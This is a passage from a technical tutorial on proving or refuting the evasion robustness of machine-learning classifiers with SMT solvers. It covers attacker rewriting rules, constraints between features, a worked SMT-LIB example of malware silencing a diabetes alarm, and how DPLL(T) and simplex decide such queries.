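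Adding P + 0.5A > 160 removes such cases, but the query is still too easy to satisfy. A 40-year-old with a pulse of 141 is barely over the threshold, so lowering the reading by one beat silences the alarm. If malware can shift the pulse by at most 8 beats, the analyst can make the query more useful by adding a margin and requiring P + 0.5A > 168. The solver then proves that the alarm stays on for every such patient.

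The standard in this formula is the classifier's own output on the true readings, so it excludes sick patients whom the classifier misses even without an attack. A standard based on a doctor's diagnosis would include them, but the solver could then return one of these ordinary errors as an attack. Requiring an alarm on the true readings and none on the altered ones limits the results to misses that tampering causes.

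### Rewriting rules with a budget

Ranges and prices per unit treat a feature in the same way whatever its starting value. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, describe the attacker with a set of rewriting rules and a budget K. Each rule names a feature and has three further parts:

- a precondition, which is an interval that the feature's current value must lie in;
- a magnitude, which is an interval of amounts that the attacker can add;
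- a cost, which the attacker pays each time the rule is used.

The attacker can apply rules repeatedly and in any order until the budget runs out.

One of their rules concerns a classifier that grades wine. If a wine has less than 11% alcohol, the attacker can raise the figure by half a percentage point at a cost of 20. We read this as allowing any increase up to half a point. Suppose the wine has 10.2% alcohol and the budget is 60, enough for three uses. Two full increases bring it to 11.2%, so the rule no longer applies. If the attacker makes the second increase smaller, the wine goes to 10.7%, then 10.99%, and the third use brings it to 11.49%.

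An SMT solver can find this plan if the query has a variable for the value after each step. With a₀ for the original level and c₁ for the cost of the first step, that step is

(a₁ = a₀ AND c₁ = 0) OR (a₀ < 11 AND a₀ ≤ a₁ ≤ a₀ + 0.5 AND c₁ = 20).

The other two steps have the same form, and the budget adds the constraint c₁ + c₂ + c₃ ≤ 60. Everything is linear, and the number of steps is at most the budget divided by the lowest cost. Calzavara and colleagues enumerate attacks instead of using a solver, trying one representative value for each interval between the trees' thresholds.

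A distance bound can't express this rule. A bound of 1.3 points around the original value would also let the attacker lower the alcohol or raise a 13% wine to 14.3%, but the rule allows no change to wines of 11% or more. Rules also handle categories with no natural distance between them. In a data set on income, the rules let a divorced person claim never to have married, but not the reverse.

The language is limited because a rule assigns the same penalty to a tiny change as to the largest one it permits, and its precondition concerns only the feature it changes. The researchers also set the penalties themselves and chose which features to attack by studying the data rather than attackers, so these limits may not cover real attackers.

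### Constraints between features

Features describe one object, so they can't take values independently. Some constraints concern a single feature. A count is a whole number, a percentage lies between 0 and 100, and a category encoded as several 0-or-1 variables must have exactly one of them equal to 1. Other constraints are arithmetic relations between features. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk classifiers, requires that a borrower's open accounts not outnumber their total accounts, and that a loan's monthly instalment agree with its amount, interest rate and term. Protocols also impose constraints, and Sheatsley and colleagues point out that a network connection can carry TCP flags only if it uses TCP.

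Such a relation can clash with the access rule, as it does for the loan instalment. At 1% interest a month over 36 months, the instalment is about 0.0332 times the loan. A borrower can ask for a smaller loan but can't edit the instalment, which the lender calculates. If the analyst marks the instalment as inaccessible, the access rule fixes its value, which also fixes the loan amount through the formula, so the solver misses every attack that uses a smaller loan. A calculated feature should have its formula but no access rule. If the interest rate can also vary, the relation is no longer linear.

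The justification for a constraint depends on the attack. Constraining a web page's features is justified because a page with impossible features can't exist. A compromised sensor, however, can send any number, so constraining its readings is justified only if the receiving system checks for impossible values and rejects them. The reactor that Inverso and colleagues studied had no such check.

A missing or excessive constraint can mislead. Suppose an alarm for stolen data goes off when a connection carries more than 250,000 bytes in 150 to 400 packets. A thief has to send 300,000 bytes and can choose the number of packets, N. The goal is N < 150 OR N > 400.

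With no further constraint, the solver may return N = 100. That attack is impossible because it would put 3,000 bytes in each packet, and a packet on this network holds at most 1,500. Adding the constraint bytes ≤ 1,500 × N requires at least 200 packets, and the solver now has to find a value of N above 400. It might return N = 500, with 600 bytes in each packet. This attack works, since anyone can send smaller packets.

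Suppose every large transfer in the training data averaged at least 1,000 bytes per packet, and the analyst adds this pattern as a third formula. N can then be at most 300, and the query becomes unsatisfiable, even though the thief's 500 small packets would still evade the alarm.

The second mistake is more dangerous. An engineer can look at an impossible attack and reject it, but an "unsatisfiable" result leaves nothing to inspect. Adding constraints can only remove solutions, so a proof that uses few constraints remains valid if others also hold. An analyst who wants a proof should therefore include only constraints that hold by definition or that the system enforces, and leave out patterns that merely hold in the data.

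### Learning constraints from data

Experts can't always list every constraint, so researchers have tried to extract them from data. Sheatsley and colleagues use an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every possible constraint of a certain form and deletes each one that some real record breaks. Their example can be read as four network connections: remote login (SSH) over TCP, address lookup (DNS) over TCP, DNS over UDP, and clock setting (NTP) over UDP. Two constraints survive:

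protocol = TCP OR service is DNS or NTP

protocol = UDP OR service is SSH or DNS

Together they require SSH to use TCP and NTP to use UDP. The algorithm needs no examples of impossible records, but it treats a combination missing from the data as impossible. A constraint that lists many values per feature can therefore exclude everything except the training records.

To avoid this, Sheatsley and colleagues' experiments allowed only one value per feature in each constraint, which admits as many inputs as possible. This is the cautious choice when the attacker may be strong, but it makes the constraints weak. With this setting, the algorithm would learn nothing from the four connections. For example, "TCP or NTP" is false for DNS over UDP.

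They learned 5,330 constraints from a data set of network intrusions and 1,995 from one of phishing pages, then ran a gradient attack on neural networks trained on the same data. Up to 82% of the resulting inputs broke the constraints. They then used a search procedure from SAT solving to try to repair these inputs by changing up to a fifth of their features. Repair restored up to 34% of the classifier's accuracy, and the researchers concluded that constraints make classifiers more robust. However, they counted every input they could not repair as correctly classified, so some of the apparent robustness came from failed repairs. On the phishing data, repair failed for about 40% of the gradient attack's inputs.

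Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, reached a different conclusion with a stronger attack. They look for a change to the input that produces a wrong label, satisfies the constraints and stays within a set limit. These requirements are nearly the same as those in the SMT query. A gradient search suited to tabular data first finds an input that gets a wrong label, and the solver Z3 then repairs that input to satisfy the constraints. With constraints learned by Valiant's algorithm, 87.6% of their attacks on phishing detection both satisfied the constraints and fooled the classifier, compared with the 60% that Sheatsley and colleagues had reported.

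In this system, Z3 receives the constraints and the cost limit but not the classifier. A repair can therefore turn the alarm back on, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no evading input exists. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies the same method to kernel machines, which include SVMs with curved boundaries. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also learns constraints from data, but penalizes each violation during the search.

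Ben-Tov and colleagues prefer denial constraints, which list conditions that cannot all be true at once. For example, if all the links on a web page are empty, 20% of them can't lead to other sites. Their mining program keeps a constraint if at most 1% of the pairs of training records violate it. They tested several sets of constraints on a bank's customer data, using genuine records and records altered to break one of four rules they treated as known.

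| Constraints | Genuine records accepted | Altered records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 from Valiant's algorithm | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 100 denial constraints | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million denial constraints | 14.4% | 100% |

The largest set rejects every altered record, but it also rejects more than 85% of the bank's real customers, so a solver using it would miss any attack that resembled one of those customers. Even the "known" rules are doubtful. One requires students to be single and no older than 35, but 0.2% of the records violate this. Another requires every administrator to have a secondary education, which is true in this data set but not in general.

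Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried their attacks on 11 real phishing pages, editing each page by hand to match the features the attack had chosen. They got up to about 55% of the pages past the detector. The mined constraints did not help here, because the mining had missed subtle relations between the proportions of different kinds of links. Attacks that only aimed to change as few features as possible were at least as easy to carry out.

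### Constraints during the search or after it

Some recent papers still run attacks without such constraints. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity classifiers, concedes that its attacks may produce invalid combinations of packet and byte counts. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lets the attacker change every feature and leaves limits on access, type and range to future work.

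Discarding invalid results after the attack is a poor remedy because it can make a classifier look almost immune. Zeng and colleagues ran a gradient attack on a neural network that predicts loan defaults. An average of 3.7 valid records with a changed label remained after filtering, compared with 2,832.3 when they enforced the instalment formula and the limits on access during the attack. On a data set of online payments, enforcing the constraints during the attack also produced more valid attacks, but freezing the features outside the attacker's control suppressed them. The rules for valid records and the limits on the attacker's access therefore need separate formulas.

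Silva and colleagues found a similar effect in their network classifier. An attack without constraints changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 in fields that should hold 0 or 1. Discounting unrealistic changes reduced the figure to 0.12%. A version that rounded each result to valid types and categories changed 42.9% of the predictions. On their robustness scale from 0 to 100, the classifier's worst-case score was 73 under the unconstrained attacks and only 13 under attacks suited to tabular data. The attacks that produced the score of 13 respect types and categories but not relations between features, so some of them may also be impossible.

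An SMT query needs no filter or repair step, because any input the solver finds must satisfy the classifier's formulas, the limits and the constraints at once.

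## A worked example: a blood-pressure reading and a diabetes alarm

Falaschi and colleagues give one example with enough numbers to work through in full. A health monitor raises a diabetes alarm when an overweight patient has high blood pressure, and malware can shift the reported blood pressure by up to 20 in either direction. They conclude that the malware can silence the alarm for the first of two patients but not for the second. The second conclusion is wrong under their own rule.

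### The rule and the patients

With weight in kilograms and height in centimetres, the rule is

overweight ⇔ (female AND weight > 0.85 × (height − 100)) OR (male AND weight > 0.90 × (height − 100))

overweight AND blood pressure > 130 ⇒ alarm = on.

The weight limits come from Broca's equations, which estimate a person's ideal weight from their height. Patient 1 is a woman who weighs 80 kg and is 165 cm tall. Patient 2 is a man who weighs 75 kg and is 180 cm tall. Both are 40, but age has no effect on this alarm.

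The paper assumes that the monitor's classifier is an SVM, but no single linear SVM could compute this rule. For a woman of 165 cm, the weight limit is 55.25 kg. The alarm is off if she weighs 80 kg and has a blood pressure of 120, or if she weighs 50 kg and has a blood pressure of 160. Halfway between these two cases, at 65 kg and 140, the alarm is on. A linear SVM's weighted sum at the halfway point is the average of its sums for the two cases, so if neither sum exceeds the threshold, the average doesn't either. The rule is therefore an illustration rather than the output of the kind of training the paper describes. A decision tree could compute it if its tests could compare weight with height.

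This makes no difference to the solver, because every comparison in the rule is still linear.

### The script

Most SMT solvers read a common language called SMT-LIB, which Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026), in *The SMT-LIB Standard*, define. In this language, the query for patient 1 is

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_LRA)

(declare-const female Bool)
(declare-const weight Real)
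(declare-const height Real)
(declare-const r Real)      ; true blood pressure
(declare-const bp Real)     ; reported blood pressure
(declare-const alarm Bool)

; the classifier
(define-fun overweight () Bool
  (or (and female       (> weight (- (* 0.85 height) 85.0)))
      (and (not female) (> weight (- (* 0.90 height) 90.0)))))
(assert (= alarm (and overweight (> bp 130.0))))

; the attacker's limits and goal
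(assert (and (<= (- r 20.0) bp) (<= bp (+ r 20.0))))
(assert (not alarm))

; patient 1
(push 1)
(assert (and female (= weight 80.0) (= height 165.0)))
(check-sat)
(get-value (r bp))
(pop 1)
```

Operators come before their arguments, so `(> bp 130.0)` means bp > 130. Despite its name, `declare-const` introduces an unknown whose value the solver can choose. Each `assert` adds a formula, and the solver has to make all of them true at once. `check-sat` starts the search, and `get-value` prints the values the solver found for the true and reported readings. `get-value` works only if the first line of the script turns on `produce-models`, where a "model" is an assignment of values to the unknowns.

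QF_LRA stands for quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. In SMT-LIB's definition of this logic, a number can multiply only a single unknown, so the script uses 0.85 × height − 85 instead of 0.85 × (height − 100).

The equals sign between `alarm` and its condition means "if and only if", so the same line can be reused later to search for false alarms.

An analyst can use the commands `push` and `pop` to replace patient 1 with patient 2 without changing the formulas for the classifier and the attacker. Microsoft's *Basic Commands*, a guide to the solver Z3, explains that `pop` removes everything added since the matching `push`.

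### Patient 1

Patient 1 is 24.75 kg over her limit of 55.25 kg, so only her blood pressure decides whether the alarm is on. The attacker's goal requires a reported reading of at most 130. The malware can lower the true reading r by at most 20, so the lowest reading it can report is r − 20. An attack therefore needs

r − 20 ≤ 130, which means r ≤ 150.

The query is satisfiable, and Falaschi and colleagues give the assignment in which the malware always reports r − 20. Other values often work too. For a true reading of 140, any reported value from 120 to 130 keeps the alarm off.

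A solver returns one assignment, not the whole range of true readings that allow an attack. The analyst can confirm the upper end of that range with two more queries. Adding `(= r 150.0)` leaves the query satisfiable, with a reported reading of exactly 130. Adding `(> r 150.0)` instead makes it unsatisfiable, because every reading the malware can report is then above 130.

The paper correctly counts a reading of exactly 150 as a breach, but Falaschi and colleagues' slides for the same work give the range as 130 < r < 150, which excludes it. Blood-pressure monitors usually display whole numbers, so a real patient could easily have a reading of exactly 150.

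### The missing condition

The script doesn't yet require a true reading that should trigger the alarm, so the solver could return a harmless case, such as a true reading of 120 reported as 110.

Falaschi and colleagues know that only true readings above 130 count as breaches, but they say so in the text and leave it out of the formulas. Someone who ran the query would have to inspect each answer and discard the harmless ones. One more line does this automatically:

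```
(assert (and overweight (> r 130.0)))
```

For patient 1, the solver must now choose a true reading above 130 and no higher than 150, and every such answer is a real breach.

The analyst can test for a missing condition of this kind by changing both values of 20 in the script to 0, so that the malware can't alter anything and the reported reading equals the true one. The original script is still satisfiable, for example with both readings at 120, so it accepts harmless cases. With the extra line, it is unsatisfiable, as it should be, because the same number can't be both above 130 and at most 130.

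### Patient 2

According to Falaschi and colleagues, an attack on patient 2 is impossible because his low weight means that he is not at risk. They give no calculation. For a man of 180 cm, the rule gives a limit of

0.90 × (180 − 100) = 72 kg.

Patient 2 weighs 75 kg, so under the rule he is overweight by 3 kg. His alarm then depends only on his blood pressure, as it does for patient 1. If his true reading is 140, the alarm should be on, and malware that reports 120 turns it off. The range of breaches is the same as for patient 1, from just above 130 to 150.

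The mistake is easy to miss because a man of this height and weight has a body mass index of about 23, which doctors usually consider healthy. The result also depends on which version of Broca's rule the monitor uses. *Comparison of five equations for estimating resting energy expenditure*, a study of healthy Chinese adults, computes a man's ideal weight as his height minus 105. Patient 2 doesn't exceed the resulting limit of exactly 75 kg, so his alarm would always be off. The same study uses height minus 100 for women, which gives patient 1 a limit of 65 kg and leaves her overweight. The paper's conclusions about both patients would be right under that version, but its conclusion about patient 2 is wrong under the version it prints.

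Falaschi and colleagues write that a solver can confirm the absence of an attack by proving that the constraints have no solution. But the constraints in the paper always have a solution for a man who really is below the limit. If patient 2 weighed 70 kg, his alarm would be off at every blood pressure, and the attacker's goal requires only that the alarm be off. The solver would return "satisfiable", and anyone who took this to mean that an attack exists would report one on a patient who should never have an alarm.

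The extra line corrects this as well. To check patient 2, the analyst adds it to the script and replaces the patient's formula with

```
(assert (and (not female) (= weight 75.0) (= height 180.0)))
```

The query is satisfiable. Changing the weight to 70 makes it unsatisfiable, because the extra line requires an overweight patient and at 70 the man isn't overweight.

An analyst can also find out which formulas a proof relies on. In SMT-LIB, a formula can carry a label, and after an "unsatisfiable" answer the command `get-unsat-core` returns the labels of a set of formulas that contradict each other. As with `get-value`, the script must enable this command with an option at the start. For the 70 kg man, the patient's formula and the extra line contradict each other, so he is safe however far the malware can shift his blood pressure. For patient 1 with a true reading above 150, any contradictory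 set must include the attacker's limits, because malware with no limits could report any number. These labels can therefore help an analyst distinguish patients who have no alarm to silence from patients whose alarm the malware is too weak to silence. However, the definition by Barrett and colleagues doesn't require the shortest possible list, so some labels may belong to formulas the proof doesn't need.

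A script of about twenty lines would have exposed the mistake about patient 2, because the solver would have found an attack, contrary to the text. But running the paper's own constraints would not have been enough, since they are satisfiable for both light and heavy patients. The solver's result also doesn't show whether the text or the rule is wrong. If the designers of a real monitor had meant to use height minus 105, the attack on patient 2 would point to an error in the rule, which they should then correct.

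### Lowering the threshold

Falaschi and colleagues suggest protecting the sensor better. They also suggest adjusting the monitor for patient 1 so that malware can't silence the alarm when her true reading is above 130, which they calculate requires a blood-pressure threshold of at most 110.

The calculation is correct. If the true reading is r, the lowest reading the malware can report is r − 20, so with a threshold of t the alarm stays on only if r − 20 > t. This has to hold for every r above 130, however close, so t can't be higher than 110. With a threshold of 111, for example, the malware could report a true reading of 130.5 as 110.5, and the alarm would stay off.

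To check the repair, the analyst changes 130 to 110 in the classifier's formula and leaves the extra line at 130:

```
(assert (= alarm (and overweight (> bp 110.0))))
(assert (and overweight (> r 130.0)))
```

The first line describes the monitor and the second describes the patients who need an alarm. The query is now unsatisfiable, because a true reading above 130 can't appear as 110 or less. If the analyst also changed the second line to 110, the query would be satisfiable, with a true reading of 120 reported as 100. The definition of who needs an alarm has to stay fixed while the monitor's threshold changes. Otherwise no threshold could pass the test, because the malware can always silence the alarm when the true reading is just above the threshold.

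With this script, the analyst has to propose a threshold and use the solver to test it. If the threshold were declared as another unknown, the solver would return one that lets an attack succeed, because the query searches for a successful attack. Finding a threshold that works against every attack would need a "for all" quantifier, which QF_LRA doesn't have.

The proof doesn't depend on patient 1's height or weight. The query remains unsatisfiable if the analyst removes the patient's formula, so the lower threshold protects every overweight patient from this malware. Adjusting the monitor only for patient 1, as the paper suggests, would leave patient 2 with the old threshold, and the malware could still silence that patient's alarm.

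The lower threshold also has costs, which the paper doesn't discuss. For an overweight patient, the two thresholds compare as follows.

| True reading | Threshold 130 | Threshold 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or less | always off | always off |
| above 90, up to 110 | always off | off, but malware can turn it on |
| above 110, up to 130 | off, but malware can turn it on | on, but malware can turn it off |
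| above 130, up to 150 | on, but malware can turn it off | always on |
| above 150 | always on | always on |

The first drawback is false alarms, which can occur even without an attack. Unaltered readings above 110 and up to 130 now set off the alarm, although the original rule treats them as safe. The threshold of 130 suggests that the rule refers to systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading. A systolic pressure of 120 is common in healthy adults, so patient 1's alarm could be on much of the time, and she or her doctor might learn to ignore it.

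The second drawback is that the malware can cause false alarms at lower true readings. With the old threshold, it could set off the alarm by adding 20 to a true reading above 110. Now a true reading above 90 is enough. To find these cases, the analyst replaces the attacker's goal with `(assert alarm)` and the extra line with a requirement that the patient be overweight and the true reading be at most 110. The solver then looks for a true reading that leaves the alarm off and a reported reading that turns it on.

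In both columns of the table, the malware controls whether the alarm sounds for readings from 20 below the threshold to 20 above it. Lowering the threshold moves this range down to readings where a silent alarm does no harm, but doesn't narrow it. Retraining the classifier can be automated, but it would also have to trade missed alarms against false ones if blood pressure remained the only evidence the classifier could use for an overweight patient.

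The repair also assumes that malware can shift the reading by at most 20. Malware that can shift it by 25 could report a true reading of 135 as 110 and silence the new alarm. To prevent this, the threshold would have to drop to 105, and still more healthy readings would set off the alarm.

It gives no protection against changes to the other features either. Patient 2 is only 3 kg over his limit, so malware that could report his weight as 72 kg would turn his alarm off at any blood pressure, whichever threshold the monitor used. Raising his reported height from 180 to 184 cm would have the same effect, because it would raise his weight limit to 75.6 kg. Patient 1's reported weight would have to fall by almost 25 kg.

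A second blood-pressure sensor would avoid some of these costs. Suppose the alarm goes on when an overweight patient has a reading above 130 on either sensor, and the malware can alter only one of them. With bp₁ for the altered reading and bp₂ for the other, the relevant formulas are

bp₂ = r

alarm = on ⇔ overweight AND (bp₁ > 130 OR bp₂ > 130).

For an overweight patient with a true reading above 130, the second sensor always turns the alarm on, so the query for a silent alarm is unsatisfiable however far the malware can shift the first reading. Unaltered readings between 110 and 130 no longer set off the alarm. The malware can still cause a false alarm by adding 20 to a true reading above 110, as it could with the original monitor. The proof assumes bp₂ = r, that is, that the second sensor is exact and the malware can't change its reading. If the sensor could be off by up to 2 in either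 direction, the analyst would replace that formula with r − 2 ≤ bp₂ ≤ r + 2, and the solver could then find a silent alarm at a true reading of 132.

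## How the solver decides and what each answer means

The queries about the blood-pressure monitor were small enough to answer by hand. For queries with thousands of comparisons, a solver combines two programs, one for logic (*and*, *or* and *not*) and one for arithmetic. Some queries need neither program because a short calculation can answer them.

### One weighted sum

Suppose an alarm goes on when 2x + y > 10, and the true readings are x = 4 and y = 4, which give a score of 12. An attacker can change x by at most 0.5 and y by at most 2. Each feature adds its own amount to the score, so the attacker does best to move every feature as far as the limits allow, downwards if its weight is positive and upwards if its weight is negative. If dᵢ is the largest allowed change to feature i, the largest possible drop in the score is

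|w₁|d₁ + |w₂|d₂ + … + |wₙ|dₙ.

Here the drop is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3, so the score can fall to 9 and evasion is possible. If the attacker can change y by only 0.5, the drop is at most 1.5, so the score stays at 10.5 or more and evasion is impossible.

This calculation is a complete answer for a linear SVM when each feature has its own range. If the attacker can alter at most k features, the analyst adds only the k largest products. The same formula gives the smallest evading change when every feature has the same limit. The score has to fall by 2 and the weights add up to 3, so the limit must be at least 2/3.

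A solver can present the negative result as a proof. The query with changes of 0.5 and 0.5 contains these three inequalities:

x ≥ 3.5

y ≥ 3.5

2x + y ≤ 10

Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 2x + y ≥ 10.5. Together with the third, this implies 10.5 ≤ 10, which is false, so no values of x and y satisfy all three. The proof consists of the multipliers 2, 1 and 1, and anyone can check it by doing the addition. By Farkas's lemma, every contradictory set of linear inequalities over the real numbers has a proof of this kind. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Monniaux, 2016) points out that a solver can pass the multipliers to a separate program for checking.

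The formula for the largest drop no longer works once the features constrain each other. Suppose the attacker can again change y by 2, but the receiving system rejects any report in which y is less than x. The formula still gives a score of 9, at x = 3.5 and y = 2, but the system would reject that report. No attack exists, because when y is at least x, the score 2x + y is at least 3x, which is at least 10.5. This query needs an arithmetic solver but still no search, because all its inequalities must hold at once.

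### Two rules

Search becomes necessary when the query contains *or*. Suppose the alarm goes on if either of these rules matches:

rule 1: x > 3 AND 2x + y > 10

rule 2: x + y > 5 AND y > x − 1

Both match at (4, 4). To keep the alarm off, the attacker has to make at least one test fail in each rule:

(x ≤ 3 OR 2x + y ≤ 10) AND (x + y ≤ 5 OR y ≤ x − 1)

Suppose the attacker can change x by at most 0.5 and y by at most 1, so that x lies between 3.5 and 4.5 and y between 3 and 5.

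Most SMT solvers follow a scheme called DPLL(T). DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed the underlying search, and T stands for the theory. The solver first replaces the four comparisons, in the order above, with p, q, r and s. This turns the attacker's goal into (p OR q) AND (r OR s), which a SAT solver can handle. The search might then go as follows.

1. The SAT solver guesses that p is true. The arithmetic solver finds a conflict, because x can't be both at most 3 and at least 3.5. It adds the clause NOT p to the formula.
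2. Since p is false, q has to be true.
3. The SAT solver guesses that r is true. The limits make x + y at least 6.5, so x + y ≤ 5 is impossible, and the arithmetic solver adds NOT r.
4. Since r is false, s has to be true. The arithmetic solver checks q and s together with the limits and finds another conflict. It adds NOT q OR NOT s.
5. The earlier clauses force both q and s to be true, and the new clause forbids it. No guess remains to be undone, so the answer is "unsatisfiable".

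The attacker could make either q or s true on its own. The readings (3.5, 3) defeat rule 1 and (4, 3) defeat rule 2, but no permitted readings defeat both.

The order of the guesses affects only how long the search takes. Real solvers skip some guesses. For example, the limit x ≥ 3.5 already makes x ≤ 3 false, so the arithmetic solver can report this before the SAT solver guesses p.

### The arithmetic check

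Step 4 uses a version of simplex, a 1940s method for optimising under linear constraints. Dutertre and de Moura adapted it for this purpose in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (2006). Their solver assigns each weighted sum to a new variable, here u = 2x + y and v = x − y, so every comparison becomes a bound on a single variable. The comparison q becomes u ≤ 10, and s becomes v ≥ 1.

The solver keeps a current value for every variable and repairs one violated bound at a time.

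| | x | y | u | v | Violated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the lower limits | 3.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.5 | v ≥ 1 |
| Raise x until v = 1 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 1 | u ≤ 10 |

To check whether u can be lowered again, the solver rewrites it as u = 2v + 3y. Since v and y are already at their lower bounds, u can't go below 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 11. The bounds v ≥ 1, y ≥ 3 and u ≤ 10 therefore contradict each other, and the coefficients 2 and 3 are the multipliers for the proof.

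This contradiction doesn't depend on the limits on x, so the solver leaves them out of its explanation. A short explanation makes a stronger clause, because the clause rules out every combination that contains those few comparisons. Dutertre and de Moura found that solvers that give minimal explanations were much faster than an older one that doesn't.

If the attacker can change y by 2, the solver can start at (3.5, 2), where u is 9 and v is 1.5. Both bounds hold, so the solver answers "satisfiable" and returns these readings.

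The equations for u and v stay the same throughout the search. When the solver guesses a comparison, it tightens a bound, and it can undo the guess by restoring the old bound, which takes almost no computation. On 1,343 benchmark problems with an hour for each, Dutertre and de Moura's solver failed on 62, while the best of the older solvers that attempted the whole set failed on 229. According to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, their method became the core of linear arithmetic in nearly every leading solver, including Z3, although it converges slowly on some problems.

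A strict inequality such as "true reading above 130" has no lowest solution, so the solver treats it as "at least 130 + δ", where δ stands for a positive number too small to matter in any other comparison. Once it has a solution, it replaces δ with an actual number small enough to keep every constraint true.

### What makes a query hard

Falaschi and colleagues left open how hard their formulas are to solve. For linear formulas, the difficulty is known from the general theory of computation and depends on how the comparisons are combined.

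If all the comparisons must hold together and the features are real numbers, the query is a linear program. Some algorithms can solve any linear program in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Simplex can take far longer on specially constructed problems, but is usually fast. A single decision tree is also manageable, because the analyst can check each leaf labeled "off" with its own linear program.

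Rule sets are harder. Any SAT problem can be turned into a question about a rule set. Give each letter of the SAT problem a feature between 0 and 1, and count the letter as true when the feature exceeds 0.5. The clause "A OR B OR NOT C" fails only when A and B are false and C is true, so write a rule that matches exactly then:

x_A ≤ 0.5 AND x_B ≤ 0.5 AND x_C > 0.5

With one such rule for every clause, the alarm is off exactly when all the clauses hold. A program that could always find a silent input quickly could therefore solve every SAT problem quickly. SAT is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Linear queries with arbitrary combinations of *and* and *or* are also NP-complete.

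Whole-number features have the same effect, even without *or*. Suppose a spammer has to lower a filter's score by 10 and has a budget of 10. Adding word A lowers the score by 7 and uses 6 of the budget, while words B and C each lower it by 5 and use 5. Word A lowers the score the most per unit of budget, but adding it leaves too little for B or C, so the spammer has to add B and C instead. Starting with the word that lowers the score the most per unit would always work if the spammer could add fractions of a word, but with whole words this is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete.

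To handle whole numbers, a solver first lets simplex find a solution that may include fractions. If the result is 2.4 threads, the solver adds the clause "threads ≤ 2 OR threads ≥ 3" and tries again. Dutertre and de Moura combine this branching with cuts, extra inequalities that remove fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. Monniaux warns that branching alone may never finish. However, only finitely many branches are possible if every feature has a lower and an upper limit.

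NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and solvers often do well on large formulas. But a formula can take a solver too long even when its answer is obvious to a person. Monniaux describes a chain of n stages, each with two routes. On one route a quantity can rise by at most 2 and then by at most 3, and on the other by at most 3 and then by at most 2. The formula is satisfiable only if the total rise can exceed 5n. It can't, since each stage adds at most 5, but that limit doesn't appear as a comparison in the formula. A plain DPLL(T) solver therefore has to rule out every combination of routes with a separate clause, which takes more than a billion clauses for 30 stages.

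Adding the fact that each stage contributes at most 5 leaves the solutions unchanged and lets the arithmetic solver refute the formula at once. For a sum of trees, the analyst can try the same approach by adding each tree's lowest possible score. Some solvers use MCSAT, a different method that derives new comparisons during the search. On this chain, its running time grows only linearly with the number of stages.

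### The smallest change

An ordinary query asks whether an attack exists within given limits. Z3 can also minimise a quantity, so it can look for the smallest limit that permits an attack. For the two rules, with the same limit e on both features, the script is

```
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(declare-const e Real)
(assert (and (<= (- 4.0 e) x) (<= x (+ 4.0 e))))
(assert (and (<= (- 4.0 e) y) (<= y (+ 4.0 e))))
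(assert (or (<= x 3.0) (<= (+ (* 2.0 x) y) 10.0)))
(assert (or (<= (+ x y) 5.0) (<= y (- x 1.0))))
(minimize e)
(check-sat)
(get-value (e x y))
```

The smallest limit is 4/3, with x = 11/3 and y = 8/3. Getting past rule 1 alone would require a limit of only 2/3, and rule 2 alone only 1/2. Getting past both requires a larger limit because the smallest change that gets past rule 1 lowers x, while the smallest change that gets past rule 2 raises it.

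Standard SMT-LIB does not include the `minimize` command. If a solver lacks it, the analyst can repeat the ordinary query with different limits. Widening the limits never removes an attack, so if one exists at 4 and none exists at 0, the smallest limit that allows an attack lies between them, and the analyst tries 2 next. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries narrow it to about 0.004.

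A smallest change doesn't always exist. If the single alarm 2x + y also went on at exactly 10, a limit of 2/3 would be too small, but any larger limit would be enough. Z3's *RELEASE NOTES* for version 5.0.0 list several corrections to its optimiser, including one for optima of this kind, which solutions approach but never reach. An analyst can check a reported minimum with two ordinary queries. The query with e set to that minimum should find an attack, and the query with e constrained to be smaller should be unsatisfiable.

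### Which features to alter, and which to protect

An attacker may care more about compromising few sensors than about keeping the shift in each one small. Z3 accepts soft constraints, which it may violate, and looks for a solution that violates as few as possible. If the analyst adds "this feature is unchanged" as a soft constraint for every feature, the solver finds an attack that alters the fewest features. The analyst can also weight each constraint by how hard the sensor is to reach.

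That search returns only one attack, but a defender may want every minimal set of features that permits an attack, meaning a set that no longer permits one if any feature is removed. *Programming Z3* (Bjørner, 2025) gives a short program that lists all the maximal satisfiable and minimal unsatisfiable subsets of a group of formulas. Applied to the "unchanged" formulas, the program finds both the minimal attacks and the minimal defences.

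Suppose the score has to fall by 10, and controlling sensor A lets an attacker lower it by at most 8, sensor B by at most 4, and sensor C by at most 3. The program might proceed like this.

| Sensors left unchanged | Largest drop | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | No attack. Protecting A alone is enough, since B and C give only 7 |
| B, C | 8 | No attack. Protecting B and C is enough, but neither would be alone |
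| B | 11 | Attack through A and C |
| C | 12 | Attack through A and B |

The program then stops, because these results determine the results for the other sets. The defender can secure either sensor A or both B and C. A successful defence must include at least one sensor from every minimal attack, and both of these do.

The list can be very long. With 20 equally useful sensors, of which an attacker needs any 10, there are 184,756 minimal sets. A list of individual attacks instead of sets would usually be infinite, because the readings are real-valued. Z3 5.0.0 added a Python function that returns all solutions, which makes sense only when the listed quantities have finitely many possible values, such as yes-or-no features.

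To explain a negative result, the analyst can ask for an unsat core, as in the blood-pressure example. Bjørner describes a Z3 setting that shortens the core until every remaining formula is necessary. A query can have more than one minimal core, so a limit absent from one may appear in another.

### "Unknown" and time-outs

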